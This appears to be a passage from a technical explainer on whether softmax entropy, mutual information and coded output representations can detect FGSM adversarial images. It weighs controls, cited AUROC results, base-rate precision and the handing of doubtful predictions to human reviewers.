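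Suppose every run gives two classes 50% each. The average output and each run have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose half the runs give one class 100% and half give the other class 100%. Each run has zero entropy and the mutual information is 0.69 nats, but the average output is the same as before, so the averaged softmax profile can't distinguish the two cases.

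### Controls for a fair FGSM test

A test has to show that a score responds specifically to the attack, rather than to any disturbance of the image or any mistake by the classifier. Scoring images with random noise of the same size shows whether the score responds to disturbance in general. The noise that most closely matches FGSM adds or subtracts ε at random for every pixel value, which gives the same largest change and, before clipping, the same L2 distance.

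Comparing attacked images with unattacked images that the model misclassifies tests whether an attack leaves any trace in the scores beyond the error. If a detector can't tell the two groups apart, it is only detecting errors. Results for successful and failed attacks also need to be reported separately, because a failed attack can lower the model's confidence in a prediction that is still correct.

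In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) compared each attacked image with a noisy copy of the original, using Gaussian noise scaled to match the attack's average L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered accuracy only from 82.6% to 79.2%, whereas the network classified 7.0% of the FGSM-attacked images correctly. Their uncertainty score was the variance of the network's outputs over 50 runs with random units switched off, so it can't be computed from a single softmax profile.

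| Dataset | FGSM image more uncertain than its clean original | FGSM image more uncertain than its noisy twin |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 68.2% |

FGSM raised uncertainty more often than noise did, but part of the apparent signal came from disturbing the image at all. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was at least as high for the noisy version as for the attacked version in nearly a third of cases. When Feinman and colleagues combined the uncertainty score with a hidden-layer density score and counted noisy images as harmless, the AUROC for FGSM was 0.906 on MNIST and 0.722 on CIFAR-10.

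Smith and Gal also included noisy images among the harmless ones, and reported successful attacks separately. Their ResNet classified photographs as cats or dogs, and about half of the FGSM attacks changed its answer. At ε = 5, apparently in gray levels, entropy had an AUROC of 0.439 for all attacked images and 0.490 for successful attacks. At ε = 10, the figures were 0.502 and 0.550. Excluding failed attacks helped slightly, but entropy stayed near chance. Smith and Gal suspected that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. Mutual information was also near chance on successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.497 and 0.491.

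A comparison with Gaussian noise gave a clearer result on street scenes. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested networks that label every pixel, using FGSM and noise of equal average strength, from 1 to 16 gray levels. Average entropy detected FGSM with an AUROC of 0.957 and noise with 0.629, so FGSM raised entropy far more than noise did. Averaging over a whole scene probably made the shift easier to see than it would be in one image's softmax profile.

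Noise used to measure false alarms also must not cause many classification errors. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) counts alarms on random noise as false alarms, but notes that stronger noise caused many errors on CIFAR-10. Flagging those images would not clearly be a mistake.

Feinman and colleagues, Smith and Gal, and Görnhardt and colleagues didn't compare attacks with naturally misclassified images. Aigrain and Detyniecki compared attacks with errors, but they made the errors with patches and didn't include noisy copies of their test images. The evidence that FGSM produces a distinctive softmax profile is therefore incomplete.

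### The same entropy, but a different image

The work on street scenes also shows that two predictions can have the same confidence and entropy but differ in another output of the network. Görnhardt and colleagues replaced the usual class scores with a code. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, any two codewords differ in half their positions, and the network predicts each position separately. A decoder finds the class probabilities that best fit the prediction. The error vector is the part of the prediction that these probabilities don't account for.

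With four classes, the codewords are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. If the network outputs 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, the first two classes get 50% each, and the fit is perfect. If it outputs 0.6, 0.5, 1, 0.5, the decoded probabilities are the same. But every codeword starts with 1, so no mixture of classes can produce the 0.6, and the error vector has a size of 0.8.

Görnhardt and colleagues grouped pixels by entropy and largest probability, then compared clean scenes with FGSM versions perturbed by 8 gray levels. Within each group, attacked pixels had a larger average error, so the attack left evidence that neither statistic contained. They report only group averages, so it is unclear how much individual attacked and clean pixels overlap. The probabilities also came from the decoder, so the comparison doesn't directly test an ordinary softmax profile.

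The extra evidence hardly improved FGSM detection. A detector that flagged scenes with many unexpectedly large errors had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.957 for entropy in an ordinary network. The extra evidence helped much more against an attack that relabels only the cars in a scene, raising the AUROC from 0.450 to 0.759. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, entropy and MSP detected FGSM better than the error vector did.

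The error vector also did not identify the cause of a disturbance. At 16 gray levels, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.964 for FGSM and 0.914 for Gaussian noise.

Part of the benefit came from removing the softmax. In another network, Görnhardt and colleagues kept one output per class but did not force the outputs to sum to one. Using the resulting inconsistencies instead of entropy raised the AUROC over all attacks and noise from 0.725 to 0.769. The code raised it further, to 0.804.

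### How many alarms are real?

The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 images are attacked, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 4,995 clean ones, so only about 1.8% of the images it flags were attacked.

The proportion of real alarms, called precision, depends on how common attacks are:

| Share of images attacked | Precision at 5% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
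|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |

Many published tests resemble the last row. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with a target false positive rate of 2%. A detector that caught 90% of attacks would have 98% precision in such a test, but about 4% if one image in 1,000 were attacked.

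Softmax scores do worse than this hypothetical detector. At a 5% false positive rate, MSP caught 28.5% of FGSM images on Aigrain and Detyniecki's CIFAR-10 network. With the same 100 attacks in 100,000 images, about one alarm in 176 would be real. Ordinary mistakes would also far outnumber attacks, since a classifier with a 5% error rate would make about 5,000 of them.

Measuring a very low false positive rate takes many clean images. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 clean images would produce one false alarm on average, too few for a reliable estimate. *VoteAlign* (2026) uses 50,000 clean images to set the threshold and another 100,000 to test it. It counts only successful attacks, made from 5,000 source images.

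### Sending doubtful images to a person

Low confidence is more useful for finding predictions that need checking, whatever the cause. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test, 43% of the images flagged by low MSP were misclassified, averaged over thresholds, compared with 5% of all images. A person can usually still recognize a cat in an FGSM-attacked image, so a reviewer can correct the label without detecting the attack. The operator can set the threshold according to how many images the reviewers have time to check.

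The right response still depends on the cause. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* gives the example of a network that detects cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan contains an implant that is rare in the training data, an expert may be able to label the scan. If the scan doesn't hold enough information to decide, the best output may be a probability that helps the patient choose further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound at all, the system should reject it. A low MSP can send all three to a reviewer, who then has to work out which case it is. An image that PGD has pushed far past the decision boundary would usually not reach the reviewer, because the network's confidence is too high.
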